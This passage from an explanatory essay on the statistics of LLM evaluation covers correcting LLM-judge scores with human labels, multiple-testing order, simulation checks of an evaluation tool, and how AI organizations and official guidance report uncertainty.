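Humans found a difference between the two answers on 49 of the 200 questions, and the judge gave both answers the same verdict on 31 of those. A judge that overlooks differences makes a comparison look more precise than it is. If humans had marked all 500 questions, the standard error would have been 2.2 points instead of 3.2. The error is larger because humans marked only 200 questions and the judge predicts their marks poorly. The questions and the prompts' own answers account for 48% of the variance, and the imperfect grading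 accounts for 52%.

The earlier formula for the value of human labels assumed unlimited judge verdicts. Arawjo gives a version for $m$ labelled questions out of $N$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-r^2(1-m/N)}.$$

Here $r^2$ is 0.27, so 200 labelled questions with the judge give the same precision as 239 without it. This $r^2$ falls between the two thresholds in Arawjo's rule of thumb, which is to drop the judge if $r^2$ is below 0.2 and to aim for at least 0.4, where each label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge.

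The formula also shows what would narrow the interval. The row with two answers per question assumes that prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance of the difference:

| Change | Human-marked pairs of answers | Standard error of A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3.2 points |
| Judge marks 5,000 questions | 200 | 3.0 points |
| Better judge ($r^2$ = 0.7) | 200 | 2.7 points |
| Better judge, which marks 5,000 questions | 200 | 2.0 points |
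| Humans mark all 500 questions | 500 | 2.2 points |
| Humans mark two answers per prompt to all 500 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| Humans mark 1,000 different questions | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Adding human-marked questions helps most. Adding questions that only the judge marks is nearly useless with this judge, but worthwhile with a better one. Collecting repeated answers to the same questions helps less than adding new questions, and the repeated answers also need human marks. None of these changes would establish a true gain of 2.5 points. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 3,070 human-marked questions, or about 920 if the better judge also marked a practically unlimited number of other questions.

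### Why the order of steps matters

Holm's procedure assumes that each p-value is valid on its own, but p-values from raw judge scores aren't. Suppose no new prompt is truly better, but all three produce longer answers and the judge's bias toward longer answers adds 1.5 points to each measured gain. Each prompt then has about an 8% chance of passing Holm's first threshold, instead of the intended 1.7%. With 5,000 judged questions, the chance rises to 78%.

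The developer should therefore correct all three comparisons for the judge's errors first, then apply Holm to the corrected p-values. That takes 800 human marks (200 questions for each of four prompts) instead of 400. A fails in either order, but the order can matter for the other prompts. If the judge underrates B, a developer who sends only the judge's favorite to the raters won't discover the mistake. Arawjo's example of written feedback, where a real improvement looked like a tie, shows how a judge can underrate a prompt.

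Screening with the judge is still a reasonable way to save money if the raters then mark the chosen prompt and the baseline on a held-out confirmation set of new questions. In the example, the raters marked some of the same questions that had put A ahead, so the corrected gain still included part of A's luck. If the three prompts were equally good and their gains had a correlation of 0.5, picking the best one would inflate its judged gain by about 0.9 points on average, and about 0.7 of that would remain in the corrected gain.

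### A careful study with a false result

The same thing can happen with real data. In Arawjo's earlier example of student essays, LLM judges found differences between topics that trained raters did not, despite "substantial" agreement with human marks. The imagined researcher follows most of the usual advice. She uses judges from six providers, gives them scored examples from a separate set of essays, and hides the topics from the two people who mark the validation sample. She also applies Holm's correction to the comparisons between topics. One pair still has a p-value of 0.0003, because the correction limits false positives from chance and this difference came from the judges' bias.

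When Arawjo used the same human marks to correct the tests, the overall p-value rose to 0.31 and no pair of topics differed significantly. The correction did more to reveal how uncertain the differences were than to shrink them. Arawjo then redrew the 120 human-marked essays 300 times. The corrected analysis produced a false finding (a significant overall test and at least one significant pair) in 3.7% of the draws.

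Tests on the human marks alone also produced a false result in 3.7% of draws, so the researcher could have avoided the mistake by ignoring the judges. Keeping the judges adds statistical power, since $r^2$ was 0.42, which made 30 human labels per topic about as informative as 47 without the judges. The raw judge scores gave the false result in every draw because redrawing changed only which essays the humans marked. Arawjo also chose these four topics because the trained raters scored them almost equally. The demonstration therefore proves that a well-validated judge can produce a spurious finding, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

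### Do sound methods stay sound when combined?

An interval method, a judge correction and a multiple-testing correction may each work when simulated separately but fail when combined. For example, the judge correction relies on a small labelled sample, and the multiple-testing correction then sets stricter thresholds that fall far in the tails of the distribution, where small-sample approximations are worst.

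Arawjo checked this by running the main function of evalstats 717,600 times on simulated data, with every method selected automatically. The simulations covered 7,176 settings, with 2 to 10 conditions, 15 to 1,000 questions and all three kinds of score. Coverage was close to the stated level for single scores, pairs and whole families of comparisons, and the false positive rate stayed under control with and without a judge correction. With three conditions, the judge-corrected tests had on average about 9 percentage points more power than tests on the human labels alone, after correction for multiple tests.

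This is good evidence about average performance but weaker evidence about any one setting. Each setting had only 100 runs, so if the false positive rate were really 5%, the estimate would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The data also came from the same simulation suite that Arawjo had used to choose the methods. And evalstats can't yet combine a judge correction with repeated runs or with two factors. It could analyze the three prompts above, but not if each question had five answers or if the prompts were tried on several models.

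### What developers and researchers report

Arawjo cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any statistical tests. Without tests, readers compare the bars on a chart by eye. In Arawjo's test of eight prompts for sorting support tickets, choosing the prompt with the highest bar on a sample of 20 tickets led to an inferior prompt 43% of the time.

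AI companies have begun to add error bars, but the bars are often hard to interpret. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) looks at several recent examples:

| Organization | What its error bars or ± figures show |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Standard errors |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled in only two views of the data |
| Scale AI | An unspecified "range" |
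| Anthropic | Bootstrap "within problems", with no stated confidence level |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, labelled |

These are examples Arawjo came across, not a systematic survey. The differences between them matter because a bar of one standard error either side contains the true value only about 68% of the time. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.8 points and their noise is independent, such bars stop touching at a gap of 3.6 points, where the p-value is still 0.16. Under Anthropic's label, the bars would also describe only benchmark accuracy, because resampling within problems leaves out data noise.

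### What official guidance asks for

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. As of early December, the updates listed by NIST's AI center included no final version.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft names data noise and prediction noise as sources of variation and warns that an analysis may miss others, such as prompt format. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks for suitably qualified claims. The Princeton researchers, who ran each agent task five times, argue that the draft should go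 further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. It then compares this model with one that scores 87 and says there may be no statistical reason to think either is better, because the intervals overlap. Overlap is the wrong test, but the conclusion holds here because even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly plus four more, the exact paired p-value would be 0.125.

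The Canadian guidance says evaluators should also disclose the judge's prompt and version and how extensively humans audited its verdicts. It says that spot checks by human reviewers can catch and correct a judge's systematic mistakes. The essay demonstration shows why such checks are not enough, since the researcher checked the verdicts and was reassured by what she found.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that includes the Canadian institute. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and use power analysis when choosing a benchmark. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so an evaluator could follow its advice and still publish A's 4-point gain as significant.

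### What readers need to recompute the uncertainty

A reader who wants to redo the analysis of the three prompts, or try a different one, needs the following:

- The mark for every answer, with identifiers for the question, the run and any group the question belongs to, such as a shared passage. For the three prompts and the baseline, this is a file of 2,000 rows. It is enough to compute paired comparisons and clustered standard errors, and with repeated runs it also separates data noise from prediction noise.
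- The judge's verdict and the human mark side by side for every answer that humans marked. The report should also state how the evaluator drew that sample, how raters settled disagreements, and whether anyone had used those answers to tune the judge.
- The judge's exact version, prompt and settings.
- Every model, prompt and metric that the evaluator tried, including those left out of the results, and which choices came before the data.
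- Whether the score estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and the method and confidence level behind each interval.

Arawjo's checklist for studies with LLM judges adds $r^2$ for each condition and the effective number of human labels, so readers can see how much the judge contributed.

Evaluators often have good reason to keep questions secret, since published ones can end up in training data. They can still publish the marks, because arbitrary question numbers work as well as the text for pairing and grouping. If even that reveals too much, they can publish counts instead. The nine counts in the table of human and judge marks, together with the judge's 39 and 19 out of 500, are enough to reproduce A's corrected gain and its standard error, but not to check for grouped questions or to compare A with B.
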